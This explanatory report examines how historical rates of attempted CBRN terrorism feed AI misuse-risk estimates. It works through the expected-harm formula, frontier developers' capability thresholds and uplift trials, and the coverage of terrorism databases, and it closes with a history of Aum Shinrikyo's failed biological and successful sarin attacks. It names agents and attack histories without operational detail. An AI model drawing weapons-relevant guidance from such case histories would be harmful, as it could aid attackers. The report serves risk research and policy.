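# Base rates of attempted mass-casualty terrorism as inputs to AI risk estimates

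## Why AI risk estimates need a rate of attempts

Mass-casualty terrorism is violence by non-state actors who mean to kill or injure large numbers of people. A small part of it involves chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Attempts to build or use these weapons are rare, but people who study artificial intelligence pay attention to them because a capable enough AI system might help someone succeed. Estimating that danger in deaths per year requires knowing or guessing how often people try, which is called the *attempt rate*.

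A rate of attempts became a practical need in late 2023, when the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI published their first frameworks for managing extreme risks from their own models. More than a dozen companies have since followed, according to *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a survey by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include both firms. In these frameworks, the companies promise extra safeguards once a model becomes dangerous enough, but the promise doesn't specify how dangerous that is.

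### The harm formula

Terrorism researchers calculated risk this way long before AI was a concern. *Danger Zone*, from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, reviewed more than 60 articles and reports and found that the field mostly treats risk as a function of threat, vulnerability and consequence, which are roughly how likely an attack is, how likely it is to work, and how much damage follows. *Estimating Terrorism Risk* (Willis, Morral and colleagues, 2005), a RAND Corporation study, recommended that the US Department of Homeland Security state risk as expected annual consequences.

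Recent work on AI uses the same arithmetic with sharper definitions. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, write it for each route of attack as

**expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success**

or, in symbols, E[H] = N × P × h. "Expected" has its statistical meaning here, an average over many possible years. If an event that kills 100,000 people has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening in any given year, it contributes 100 expected deaths per year, although in almost every actual year nobody dies of it.

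N, the attempt rate, is the number of independent attempts per year along the route in question. An attempt is a stated level of effort towards an attack, but researchers set the threshold differently. One may count a person who asks about a poison, while another counts only a group that has begun to make one. P, the success chance, is the probability that an attempt that meets the threshold causes harm. N and P have to use the same threshold. A modeller who takes N from a list of every plot and threat, and P from a study of skilled people already working in a laboratory, will greatly overestimate deaths by applying the success rate of a few serious attempts to many idle schemes. The last term, h, is the average harm from a successful attack, usually measured in deaths or money.

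Modellers often break the terms down further. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) splits N into the number of actors who carry out a given type of attack and the number of attempts each makes per year. It models P as a sequence of steps, each with its own chance of success. If an attack needs five steps, and each has a 50% chance of success once the earlier ones have succeeded, P is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. P can't exceed the chance of success at the hardest step, so it may stay low even after a large improvement at an easy step.

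*Uplift* is the increase in an attacker's chance of success, or in the harm done, that comes from using an AI system. To find what it costs in expected deaths, Anterola and colleagues compute N × P × h twice, once for a world without the AI system and once with it, and subtract. In principle all three terms can move. Suppose for the moment that only the success chance does, from P₀ to P₁. The added harm per year is then

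N × (P₁ − P₀) × h

and the attempt rate multiplies the whole of the difference. The same improvement in attackers' odds costs ten times as many expected lives if there are ten times as many attackers.

### What tests of AI systems can show

A *capability threshold* is a level of AI ability at which a developer or regulator requires added safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) distinguishes it from a *risk threshold*, which states an unacceptable level of risk in numbers, such as the likelihood or severity of an outcome. Nearly all the thresholds companies have set are capability thresholds. OpenAI's "High" level for biology, for instance, covers a model that gives novices meaningfully more help than the tools available in 2021 in creating known biological or chemical threats. If a model reaches this level, or the company cannot rule out that it has,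 the company must put added safeguards in place before release.

Such wording is hard to apply. Anthropic has a comparable threshold for help to people with basic technical backgrounds. Anterola and colleagues report that in April 2026 the company conceded it is hard to be confident whether a given model passes it. Google DeepMind's threshold is even harder to apply without an attempt rate, because it refers to uplift that results in "additional expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm is N × P × h, so if the threshold is taken literally, nobody can say whether a model has crossed it without a value for N.

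The companies' evidence comes from tests. Some compare a model's score on a set of questions with the scores of human specialists, and others are trials with people. In a RAND exercise that Anterola and colleagues describe, some teams planned an attack with a language model and others with the internet alone, and the researchers found no statistically significant difference in how viable the plans were. In Anthropic's own uplift trials, Claude Opus 4.5 raised participants' scores 1.97-fold, just under the doubling that the company had named in advance as its signal. A later model, Opus 4.6, seemed slightly less helpful. The samples were small and Anthropic gave no confidence intervals, so these differences may be noise.

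Even if the doubling were solid and carried over from a trial to the world, it would be a doubling of P, the chance of success. Anterola and colleagues call P the term that AI capability affects most immediately, and nearly all this testing concerns it. A trial cannot measure N, because every participant tries only after being recruited to do so, and the data therefore don't show what proportion of people in the wider world would try.

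Murray and colleagues criticise the companies' frameworks for measuring what models can do, which is a source of risk, while leaving out such things as the behaviour of the people who might misuse them. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) illustrates this gap by asking how much more likely a major epidemic would become if a study found that an AI system let 10% more science graduates carry out a dangerous procedure. His answer needs, among other things, a rate at which such people try, which he had to build from case histories, comparisons with other kinds of event and expert opinion.

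Tests are still worth running. They can show that a model adds almost nothing to P, the chance that an attempt succeeds. In that case N, the number of attempts, hardly matters, because multiplying it by almost no increase gives almost no added risk. N starts to matter when the tests find an increase, which is also when a developer has an important decision to make.

### Working backward from a tolerated harm

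The formula also runs in reverse. A developer or regulator who can say how much expected harm is tolerable can solve for the success chance at which that limit is reached:

highest tolerable P = tolerated harm per year ÷ (N × h)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a regulator will tolerate 100 expected deaths per year from one kind of attack, and that each successful attack kills 100,000 people. The regulator can then accept one success per thousand years on average. The more attackers there are, the lower each one's chance of success must be to stay within that limit.

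| Attempts per year (invented) | One attempt every | Highest tolerable success chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | year | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 10 years | 1% |
| 0.01 | 100 years | 10% |

If an attempt without AI has a 0.5% chance of success, which is another invented figure, then one attempt every ten years gives an expected toll of 50 deaths per year. A model that doubles attackers' chance of success would bring the toll to the limit. With one attempt every century, the toll without AI is 5, and a model could raise the chance of success twentyfold before reaching the limit. With one attempt per year, the toll is 500 even without AI, which is already over the limit. A developer could see identical test results in all three cases and have reason to stop in one and carry on in another, purely because of the figure it had assumed for N.

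An error in h matters just as much. If the attack kills a million people instead of 100,000, every entry in the right-hand column falls by a factor of ten. But h describes physical events, so researchers can study it through past outbreaks, accidents and simulations, even if no terrorist attack has occurred.

The example limits the total risk. A developer might instead limit only the risk its own model adds, in which case the limit applies to the rise in P. Both kinds of limit require an attempt rate. The Frontier Model Forum describes both approaches and finds a drawback in each. A fixed historical standard could put a careful company at a disadvantage while others press ahead, and a marginal standard could let risk rise gradually as each new model adds a little to the existing level.

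Some industries set numerical limits on risk. US aviation rules, as Murray and colleagues recount, require that failures which would prevent a safe flight and landing occur less than once per billion flight hours, or one catastrophe per 114,155 aircraft-years. AI developers have published nothing comparable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives a score of 0% for fully quantitative risk tolerance to a framework that defines severe harm as the death or injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This definition specifies the size of the harm but not its frequency. Legislators in California and New York likewise define catastrophic risk by an event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than a billion dollars' damage.

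For now, outside analysts do the backward calculation to work out what a company's threshold implies. A company that sets a threshold without it still makes an assumption about N, because any level of permitted uplift is reasonable only for some range of attempt rates. Anterola and colleagues favour expected harm as the common unit. They would use the calculation to set capability thresholds and a fuller review to decide whether to release a particular model.

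### Base rates, reference classes and person-years

If tests cannot supply N, it has to come from history or from judgement, which usually starts from history. The usual starting point is a *base rate*, the frequency of an event in a defined group over a defined period. To estimate the chance that a particular wooden house will burn down next year, an insurer starts with the share of such houses that burned in recent years, then adjusts for the owner's faulty wiring.

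The *reference class* is the group of past cases that the insurer judges similar enough to use. Choosing one is fairly easy for houses but not for a CBRN attack, where the class might be all terrorist attacks, all plots in which someone sought a CBRN weapon, or only those plots by people with scientific training and no organisation behind them. A broad class has plenty of cases, but most are poor guides to the event in question. Narrowing the class leaves better guides, but perhaps only two or three, so a single doubtful case can change the rate by half.

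Rates for individuals also need a unit that accounts for the number of people. A *person-year* is one person observed for one year, so 1,000 people followed for ten years make up 10,000 person-years. Suppose, in another invented case, that researchers found one attempt per ten million person-years among people with a certain skill. If a million people have that skill, the expected number of attempts is 0.1 per year, the middle row of the table, and it rises to one per year if ten million people have it, without anyone becoming more violent. Righetti states his rates this way, as attempts per million people per year, with separate figures for different levels of training.

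Engineers who assess nuclear plants can often draw on historical failure rates for pumps and valves, as the Frontier Model Forum notes, whereas numerical estimates of AI risk tend to come from consulting experts. Unlike pumps, which fail without intent, attackers choose their methods and may drop one that has become difficult or take up one that has become easy.

Cybercrime falls somewhere in between. The FBI's complaint centre logged 859,532 complaints in 2024, with reported losses of $16.6 billion, so modellers of AI-assisted hacking at least have attacks to count. Even with this many reports, the estimate of global damage that Anterola and colleagues adopt, about $500 billion per year, has a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, a tenfold range.

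For biological weapons they decline to assign N a value. In their view, the base rate of sophisticated modern attacks, attempted or successful, is effectively zero, so there are no outcomes against which to check a model of such attacks. Their caution is reasonable, but a modeller cannot set N to zero, because the formula would then give zero deaths whatever an AI system can do, and every capability threshold would be pointless. The record is still informative, because, as Murray and colleagues point out, the lack of biological attacks in recent years sets an upper bound on the risk. Fifty years without an attack would make a rate of one per year very hard to believe, but would be unsurprising if the true rate were one per century.

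The quiet years cannot show whether the rate is one per century or one per millennium, and a threshold may depend on that difference. Waiting longer would not help much. In the middle row of the invented table, if a regulator's limit were met exactly, there would be one success every thousand years, so nobody would live long enough to find out whether the estimate was right. Righetti cites earlier work that describes the same difficulty with rare events, where checking forecasts against the past gives little evidence of their accuracy. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* that risk estimates for such events may give a very broad plausible range when a policymaker wants a single cutoff.

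Attempts are more common than successes, however, so a modeller who counts them has more data than one who counts only completed attacks. Some attempts left behind court files, budgets, confessions and failed devices, and researchers have spent decades compiling this evidence into databases and case histories. How narrow a range for N can a modeller derive from these records?

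## What counts as an attempt, and what the databases record

The base rate depends on which recorded events a modeller counts as attempts. The events researchers list may have little in common beyond the kind of weapon. One entry may be a private enquiry about buying spent nuclear fuel, and another a nerve gas attack on a subway.

The National Consortium for the Study of Terrorism and Responses to Terrorism (START), a research centre at the University of Maryland, compiles the largest collection of CBRN events involving non-state actors. START also runs the Global Terrorism Database, which lists terrorist attacks with weapons of every kind. *Bioterrorism and Biocrimes* (Carus, 1998), a working paper for the US National Defense University, covers only biological weapons. It includes every case Carus could find in open sources from 1900 onwards, and he kept adding to it until the end of 2000.

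### The ladder from interest to mass casualties

Researchers sort cases by the furthest stage a person or group reached between a first thought and a catastrophe. The wording varies, but the stages fall in roughly this order.

| Stage | What the person or group has done | Who counts it |
|---|---|---|
| Expressed interest | Discussed using a CBRN agent | START, Carus |
| Early plot | Taken a step that might lead to a plot, such as hiring a scientist with a relevant specialty | START |
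| Pursuit | Planned an attack, or tried and failed to get an agent | START, Carus |
| Acquisition | Got an agent but not used it | START, Carus |
| Attempted use | Tried to release an agent and failed | START, Carus, Global Terrorism Database |
| Use | Released an agent | START, Carus, Global Terrorism Database |
| Mass-casualty use | Killed or injured large numbers | No separate category; researchers note casualties case by case |

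Not everyone climbs from the bottom. An insider, someone whose job gives legitimate access to dangerous materials or skills, may start at acquisition.

The ladder also measures how far a group got, regardless of how much harm it intended. Carus counts Dark Harvest among the few groups that used a biological agent. It took soil from a Scottish island where the British military had tested an anthrax bomb and dumped it at a British research establishment to protest against the contamination, apparently with no wish to hurt anyone. R.I.S.E., a group founded by Steven Pera and Allan Schwander, meant to wipe out most of humanity and begin again, but it is not listed among the users. A modeller who counts only uses would therefore include Dark Harvest and leave out R.I.S.E.

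### What each source lets in

START's main list began as the Profiles of Incidents involving CBRN and Non-State Actors (POICN) database. To qualify, an event has to be intentional, involve actual, planned or threatened violence, and come from people acting independently of a state and with an ideological motive, which excludes ordinary poisoners. *A Global Picture of Non-State Actors and CBRN* (Ackerman, Binder and Iarocci, 2014) sorts the entries into three categories. "Plot/pursuit" runs from a group discussing the possibility of a CBRN weapon up to a failed attempt to get one, "possession" covers groups that obtained an agent without using it, and "attack" covers any use. Of the 88 American events in the database at the time, 47 were attacks, 6 were cases of possession and 35 were plots or failed acquisitions.

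Press reports of CBRN plots are often unreliable, so START grades its evidence, using a procedure that Breiger, Pinson and Ackerman describe in *From Factors to Actors*. Researchers rate every source for competence and objectivity and discard those that fail. They then grade the event by the independent sources that remain. An event with a single source, or with several that repeat one original, gets the lowest grade. An event with two independent sources gets the middle grade. The top grade requires three independent sources, or two with competing biases, such as newspapers on opposite sides of a conflict. Just over half the events received the top grade.

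Carus got a similar result when he checked his own list. Open sources mention 54 cases in which a terrorist group allegedly took an interest in biological agents, and he could substantiate 27 of them. A modeller who requires good evidence therefore loses about half the cases in both collections, even before changing the definition.

START's totals also change as its researchers reconsider old entries. Breiger and colleagues reported 534 events for 1990 to 2015, and Binder and Ackerman (2019), in *Pick Your POICN*, reported 517 for 1990 to 2017. The later total is smaller despite covering two more years, so START must have removed or merged at least 17 entries.

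POICN is now online as the Violent Non-State Actor CBRN Event Database, which is consistently updated, according to START's *Violent Non-State Actor CBRN Data Portal*. Binder (2025), in *Foundational Datasets*, reports 593 events from 1990 to June 2024, of which 284 were attacks or attempted attacks. START has also built a prototype Criminal CBRN Event Database for cases without an ideological motive, using almost the same coding rules.

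The Global Terrorism Database defines a terrorist attack as the threat or use of violence by a non-state actor to achieve a political, economic, religious or social goal through intimidation or coercion, according to Our World in Data's *The Global Terrorism Database*. Events must also meet two of three other criteria. The database excludes plots that never reached an attempt. In *Terrorism-Related Chemical, Biological, Radiation, and Nuclear Attacks*, Tin, Granholm and colleagues (2021) searched it for attacks with CBRN weapons. After leaving out ambiguous cases, they found 390 incidents between 1970 and 2018, fewer than 0.3% of all attacks in the database.

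Carus dropped the requirement of intimidation because he thought it would exclude people whose goal is mass killing itself and people who want to spread disease without anyone suspecting an attack. He found so few terrorist cases that he also included criminals and covert state operations, which he argued face many of the same technical obstacles.

| Source | Who and what it covers | Period | Cases | Updating |
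|---|---|---|---|---|
| START's CBRN Event Database | Ideological non-state actors, any CBRN agent | 1990 to June 2024 | 593 events, 284 of them attacks or attempts | Continuing, according to START |
| START's Criminal CBRN Event Database | Non-state actors without ideology | Mainly 2014 to 2023 | 71 events, 48 of them attacks or attempts | Prototype |
| Global Terrorism Database | Terrorist attacks with any weapon | 1970 to 2020 (CBRN search to 2018) | 390 CBRN incidents | Further annual updates planned |
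| Carus | Terrorists, criminals and others, biological agents only | 1900 to 2000 | 269 researched, 180 confirmed | Ends with the February 2001 revision |

The end date for the Global Terrorism Database comes from RCCC's *Global Terrorism Database*, a college library guide that may be out of date. START has also created a newer database that covers only the United States. It includes failed and foiled events as well as successful ones, according to START's *Terrorism and Targeted Violence (T2V) in the United States Data Codebook*, revised in October 2026.

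### What START has recorded

Binder finds at least one chemical agent in 76.9% of the 593 events, biological agents in 22.3%, radiological material in 9.6%, and attempts to get nuclear material in 3%. The shares add up to more than 100% because some plotters considered several kinds of weapon.

Of the biological events, 51% involved a toxin, a poison made by a living organism. A toxin can kill the people it reaches, but it cannot start an epidemic because it cannot multiply or pass from person to person. Of the 284 attacks and attempted attacks, 28 used a biological agent, and all of those since 2011 have used a toxin. Binder adds that sophisticated work with biological agents is extremely uncommon and, where it occurs, is done by criminals with inside access.

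Formal groups account for 64.4% of events, individuals for 14.2%, and small cells for 7.8%. These cells have two to nine people who share an ideology but take no orders from a larger organisation. START does not know who was responsible for the rest. This breakdown matters for AI risk because the people AI companies worry about helping are often novices working alone. They are a minority in these data, though individuals who gave up early are also less likely to have been recorded.

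Islamist actors account for the most events, 199, followed by ethnonationalists with 126. Cults have 44 and left-wing actors 41. START gives a "success" percentage for each ideology, but this is only the share of events that got as far as an attack or an attempt. It is 35% for Islamists, 9% for the right wing (2 of 22 events) and 100% for anti-abortion extremists (22 of 22). These percentages are weak evidence of competence. Some anti-abortion extremists probably planned such attacks and gave up. Anti-abortion cases likely came to notice only when somebody attacked a target, while the police found most of the right-wing plots beforehand.

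The toll is small given these weapons' reputation. START recorded 546 people killed by CBRN effects in these attacks and at least 5,845 injured. It counted 65 attacks with deaths, which Binder gives as 31.3% of the total, but 65 of 284 is 22.9%. For another 28 attacks, there is too little public information to determine the number of deaths, so the true share could be from 23% to 33%. Attacks known to have killed people killed about eight each on average.

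Tin and colleagues report 930 deaths from their 390 incidents, only nine of them from biological agents. Their longer period explains part of the gap with START's figure. START also counts only deaths from the CBRN agent itself, so it leaves out anyone killed by a bomb's blast, even if the bomb also carried a chemical.

### The decline since 2000

START's yearly totals rose quickly in the early 1990s and have generally fallen since about 2000. The last year with more than ten events of any kind was 2017. The average over the whole period is 17 a year, so the years up to 2017 must have averaged about 19 or more.

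A few organisations produced most of the peaks in attacks. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo caused the surge of the early 1990s, al-Qaeda in Iraq that of 2007, and its successor, Islamic State, that of 2014 to 2017. There was a smaller rise in 2010, when nine of the twelve attacks took place in Afghanistan. The year 1998 stands out because the Chinese government reported 22 events by a single group that year, and only two others in the entire period. Since 2021, every attack START has recorded took place in Ukraine or Russia.

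The number of plots that stopped short of an attack rose fairly steadily from 1990 to 2005, dropped sharply, and then revived twice. The second revival, from 2015 to 2020, included 36 known plots that plotters abandoned or authorities broke up, and it trailed the rise and fall of Islamic State's attacks by a year or two. Binder thinks these changes follow enforcement. If he is right, a rising count of plots may partly reflect more intensive policing.

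The downward trend from 2000 to the late 2010s seems fairly reliable, but the low figures for the past few years may yet rise, because information about plots often surfaces years later. When START went back to look for cases it had missed, it searched only as far back as January 2000. This should have raised the counts after 2000 relative to those of the 1990s, yet the decline remains.

Carus, writing just before the decline began, thought terrorists' interest in biological agents was growing, because 19 of his 27 confirmed terrorist cases dated from the 1990s. At an earlier stage of the same project, only three of 12 cases had dated from that decade. Further research had reversed the apparent trend, which is a reason to be cautious about any trend based on a couple of dozen cases.

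The United States accounts for 21.1% of START's events and 187 of the 541 people in a companion database of individual perpetrators. Binder suspects this is due more to the relative openness of American courts than to a greater number of American plotters. START uses only public sources, so a plot in a country with closed courts may leave no record.

### How the definition moves the rate

Dividing START's counts by the 34.5 years from January 1990 to June 2024 gives a rate for each definition. Binder reports the biological events as percentages, so those counts are approximate.

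| What counts as an attempt | Events | Per year | On average, one every |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any CBRN event, from discussion upwards | 593 | 17.2 | 3 weeks |
| Any CBRN attack or attempted attack | 284 | 8.2 | 6 weeks |
| Any biological event, including toxins | about 132 | 3.8 | 3 months |
| Any biological event with no toxin involved | about 65 | 1.9 | 6 months |
| Any CBRN attack known to have killed someone | 65 | 1.9 | 6 months |
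| Any biological attack or attempted attack, including toxins | 28 | 0.8 | 15 months |

The highest rate is 21 times the lowest, although every row comes from the same researchers, years and coding rules. The regulator in the earlier invented example will accept one successful attack per thousand years. Each attempt could then have at most a 0.006% chance of success if there are 17.2 attempts a year, or about 0.12% if there are 0.8.

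None of these rows isolates attempts at mass killing. Carus comes closer because he coded perpetrators' objectives. He lists mass murder as an objective in four of his confirmed terrorist cases, though his table gives a total of three for that row, and he names only two groups that clearly had this objective, R.I.S.E. and Aum Shinrikyo. Four cases between 1900 and 2000 is 0.04 a year, and START's rate for biological events of all kinds is nearly a hundred times higher. The two rates measure different things, and although they also cover different periods and Carus surely missed cases, no plausible number of missed cases would explain the difference.

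Any of these rates can serve as N if P starts from the same stage. About 28 of START's 132 biological events, or 21%, reached an attack or attempt. P must therefore include that 21% if N is 3.8 biological events a year, but not if N is 0.8 attacks or attempts a year. Both choices give the same expected deaths.

The choice still matters for AI risk estimates. If an AI system helped more plotters get from a plan to an attack, raising the 21% to 40%, the first model would show a rise in P, where tests of AI systems could detect it. The second would show a rise in N, and a modeller who had fixed N at its historical value would miss the effect. That is a good reason to count attempts from planning or pursuit, even though the evidence is poorer there. Like the "success" percentages, the 21% needs caution because it describes plots that became public, and the share among all plots is probably lower.

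### The Rajneeshee salmonella poisonings

Some cases fit none of these categories well. In September 1984 members of the Rajneeshees, a religious cult with a large commune in rural Oregon, contaminated restaurant salad bars with salmonella, a bacterium that causes food poisoning. The cult wanted to keep people in the town of The Dalles from voting in a coming election. An estimated 751 people fell ill and about 45 went to hospital, but nobody died. Carus calls it the only bioterrorist attack up to 2000 with verified human illness.

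The case is at the top of the ladder if injuries count as mass casualties, and one stage below if only deaths do. It would probably fall just short of the 50-victim threshold in the California and New York laws if serious injury means hospitalization. The cult aimed to make people temporarily ill, so a count of attempted mass killings would exclude it.

Motive also complicates classification. Carus points out that official definitions of terrorism generally require an intent to intimidate a government or the public. The Rajneeshees meant their outbreak to look natural, so it could not have intimidated anyone, and under a strict reading their attack would not be terrorism. It meets Carus's definition, which requires only an ideological purpose.

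START's Event Database begins in 1990, so it omits the Oregon salmonella case. In the Global Terrorism Database, Tin and colleagues find five biological incidents involving salmonella. Some or all of these are probably the Oregon restaurants, entered separately. If so, one cult's campaign accounts for up to five of the 31 biological attacks recorded since 1970 and most of the 806 injuries from them.

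The case is decent evidence that an organised group can obtain a common bacterium and use it on the public, but poor evidence of how often people seek to kill thousands. It should be counted in N only if h allows for attacks that kill nobody. It also shows how long official records can take to appear, since the first official account of the poisonings was published in 1997, 13 years after the event.

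### Insurgents and chemical weapons

Al-Qaeda in Iraq was fighting a war when it carried out its 2007 attacks, several of them with chlorine. Sources differ on whether to count such attacks as terrorism. START's Event Database includes them. One of the Global Terrorism Database's criteria is that the act must fall outside legitimate warfare, which an attack on a market meets more easily than one on soldiers. If START's analysts have doubts, they can keep the case and mark it as possible guerrilla action, and users can then filter it out. Tin and colleagues excluded ambiguous cases. Carus would include guerrillas only if they used a biological agent covertly and by improvised means.

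Binder finds that at least 122 of the 284 attacks, or 43%, happened where and when an insurgency was active. Excluding them lowers START's rate from 8.2 attacks a year to 4.7 or less. Every attack since 2021 has been in Ukraine or Russia, both of which Binder lists among the insurgency locations, so a modeller who removed wartime attacks might find hardly any left in those years.

Binder argues that researchers have done harm by grouping insurgents with terrorists, as they have for decades. Insurgents often have more money and safer territory, and they use chemicals for military purposes. They have shown very little serious interest in biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The distinction therefore matters little for a model of engineered epidemics, but a model of chemical attacks on civilians in a peaceful country should exclude most insurgent cases.

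The "chemical" category also includes attacks that were not attempts to cause mass casualties. Breiger and colleagues describe a POICN entry in which two men on motorcycles sprayed acid at girls walking to school in Kandahar in 2008, blinding two of them. START's rules count this as a CBRN event.

### Hoaxes

Hoaxes are the easiest cases to rule out as attempts, and they inflate a careless count the most. Of Carus's 180 confirmed cases, 137 were threats or hoaxes. The other 43 include 14 terrorist cases, 27 criminal cases and 2 uncertain ones. Carus could not tell whether terrorists or criminals were responsible in 97 cases, almost all of them anthrax hoaxes.

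Hoax letters containing harmless powder should not count towards N. Their senders want to frighten people, which requires no weapon, so the letters are almost no evidence of how many people are trying to make anthrax. Threats from people who have a biological agent are different, and Carus kept a separate group for threats in which the perpetrator probably or certainly had one.

Police statistics are prone to the same inflation. In 1998 FBI director Louis Freeh told the Senate that the bureau had investigated 114 cases involving chemical, biological or other weapons of mass destruction in the previous year, nearly seven times START's average for CBRN events of every kind worldwide. Carus noted that the legal definition of such a weapon includes ordinary bombs and grenades, although he thought Freeh meant only nuclear, biological and chemical cases. Even if so, the figure counts investigations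 rather than attempts, and many of them may have turned out to be hoaxes or nothing at all.

### Crimes without ideology

START excludes crimes without ideology from its main list, but the boundary is not strict. Because something about the target or setting suggested an ideological element, the Event Database includes 43 entries that START labels criminal. But it omits four of the five toxin attacks aimed at US presidents since 2012, because those were plainly criminal.

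A coder who decides that the 2001 anthrax letters had a personal motive could leave the best-known biological attack in American history out of a count of terrorism.

The 71 events in START's criminal database caused at least 3,180 injuries and 64 deaths, mostly in a single decade, and individuals were responsible for 87.3% of the events. Some of the worst harm was unintended, caused by people who did not know or did not care what would happen. One criminal group released an irritant chemical in Hawaiian nightclubs five times between 2015 and 2017, and even after a long trial nobody had published a count of the injured.

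In START's database of perpetrators, which goes back to 1932, twelve individuals carried out plots that killed five or more people, for a total of 203 deaths. All twelve had a criminal motive, and only one is known to have had an advanced education. None was a lone actor with an ideology, the type that AI risk discussions often describe.

It makes little sense for a model of AI misuse to exclude criminals by motive alone, because an AI system that helps someone make a poison helps a jealous spouse as much as a terrorist. But most poisoners want to kill one person, so counting them helps little in estimating how often people try to kill thousands. A better rule, which no published count uses, would include anyone who attacks the public indiscriminately, whatever the reason. START has found such people among the criminals, often trying to harm an employer or a business rival.

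START's data give only a rough idea of how much including criminal cases could raise the rate of biological attacks and attempts. The criminal database lists nine, nearly as many per year as the 0.8 in the main list. Adding them would roughly double that rate, but all nine used toxins, so the rate for agents that can spread from person to person would not change.

### One campaign or many attempts

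N is the number of independent attempts, but databases count events, and the two numbers can differ widely. The 22 Chinese events of 1998 came from one group, which may have decided once to use poison and carried out that decision many times. In Sydney in 2017, a cell directed by Islamic State planned a chemical attack, dropped it, tried to put a bomb on an aircraft, and then returned to a chemical plot before the police intervened. This might count as one attempt, two, or three if the bomb is included.

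Plotters who abandon CBRN weapons do not always give up on violence. START records 32 abandoned CBRN plots, 12 of which led to a plot with conventional weapons. A modeller who counts each change of plan as a separate attempt will overstate the number of people attempting attacks, though not necessarily the danger they pose.

Murray and colleagues split N into actors and attempts per actor, which deals with this reasonably well. Counted this way, the three large surges of attacks in START's record become three actors, two of them the same organisation at different stages, and the evidence about organised groups consists of what a handful of them did with their people and money.

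## Organised weapons programmes: Aum Shinrikyo, al-Qaeda and Islamic State

Most of what researchers know about organised CBRN programmes comes from Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult; al-Qaeda, the jihadist network behind the 11 September 2001 attacks; and Islamic State, which held large parts of Iraq and Syria between 2014 and 2017. All three had money, staff, premises and leaders who could order people to keep working after a failure, so their histories are the best evidence of how far a non-state group can get. The programmes are also hard to count, because one can run for years and release weapons dozens of times or not at all.

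### Aum Shinrikyo

Shoko Asahara, a partly blind acupuncturist born Chizuo Matsumoto, founded Aum in Tokyo in 1984 as a yoga studio. By the end of 1989 it had about 4,000 members, including 390 who had given up their families and property to live as monks and nuns. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan, about two dozen properties there, and offices in the United States, Germany and Russia.

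The fullest account of Aum Shinrikyo's weapons work is *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2011), a study for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, began interviewing imprisoned members in 2008. Interviews lasted an hour at most, the prison allowed no recording, and the head of the biological programme did not take part. Many interviewees were on death row. After more interviews, the team corrected parts of its account in the second edition, which appeared in Japanese as *オウム真理教* (2012).

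Asahara taught in the mid-1980s that his followers could avert a coming apocalypse. Later he taught that only they would survive it, and finally that they should bring it about. The violence also escalated gradually. In 1988 senior members secretly burned the body of a follower who had drowned during a ritual, because the death might have spoiled Aum's application for legal status as a religion. In 1989 they strangled a member who knew of the cover-up and wanted to leave, and later killed a lawyer who represented members' families, along with his wife and one-year-old son. Bleek argues in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* that these crimes lowered the inner circle's inhibitions and made it hard for anyone to leave. Bleek worked on the early stages of the CNAS research, so his account is not independent of it.

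Aum also ran 25 candidates in the February 1990 parliamentary election, and Asahara received 1,783 of about 500,000 votes. The campaign cost around $7 million, and one senior member fled with another $1.5 million. Asahara had decided beforehand to treat defeat as a divine signal to go ahead with destruction. He then ordered his followers to get botulinum toxin, a bacterial poison.

About a dozen senior members of Aum Shinrikyo did most of the work on its weapons programme and carried out the attacks themselves. They included a virologist, a doctor and a chemist with a master's degree. Ordinary members staffed the facilities, often without knowing what they were for. Stratfor's *The Japanese Death Cult's String of Futility* (2018) puts the cost of the whole programme at tens of millions of dollars.

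Aum's biological work failed every time. In 1990 members used three trucks to spray what they hoped was botulinum toxin at two US naval bases, Narita airport, the parliament, the Imperial Palace and the headquarters of a rival religious group. Nobody fell ill and the police noticed nothing. One member who had fallen into a tank of the liquid and nearly drowned also showed no symptoms. Asahara had invited his followers to a seminar on a distant island so that they would escape the disaster, and about 1,000 people came.

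That autumn the police arrested three leaders for fraud over a land purchase, unaware that Aum was building chemical weapons facilities on the land. After the arrests, Aum's leaders expected an imminent raid and dismantled their chemical and biological facilities. They started again in 1992, this time with anthrax, and in 1993 released material in Tokyo that harmed no people. Neighbours complained of the smell and the police collected samples, but nobody tested them until after the 1995 subway attack. Another attempt with botulinum toxin in 1993 also failed. Bleek thinks the most likely explanation is that Aum never had a dangerous form of either organism.

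Aum had also been working on chemical weapons, which gradually replaced its biological ones. In June 1994 members released sarin, a nerve agent, in the city of Matsumoto, hoping to kill judges hearing a commercial dispute involving the cult. The judges survived, but the wind shifted and eight people died in a nearby apartment building, according to Fox News. On 20 March 1995 members released sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and sending about 6,000 to hospital. These figures total 21 deaths, but CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) gives 20. The police then arrested Asahara and most of the leadership, which ended the programme. Japan hanged him and six followers in July 2018, according to The Strategist's *Aum Shinrikyo's legacy of toxic terror* (2018).

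Aum Shinrikyo's nuclear effort hardly got started. The group bought land in Australia to prospect for uranium, and members searched Nikola Tesla's archive in Serbia for notes on a machine that could cause earthquakes.

Danzig and colleagues trace many of the failures to how Aum was organised. The leaders kept the work within a small trusted group, which kept it secret but cut them off from people with the right skills. The head of biology, for example, was a virologist with little experience of growing bacteria. The strict hierarchy made money and labour available quickly but gave control to people poorly equipped to judge the science. According to CNAS, leaders also exaggerated their progress to please Asahara. Danzig's team expects other secretive groups to face the same problems.

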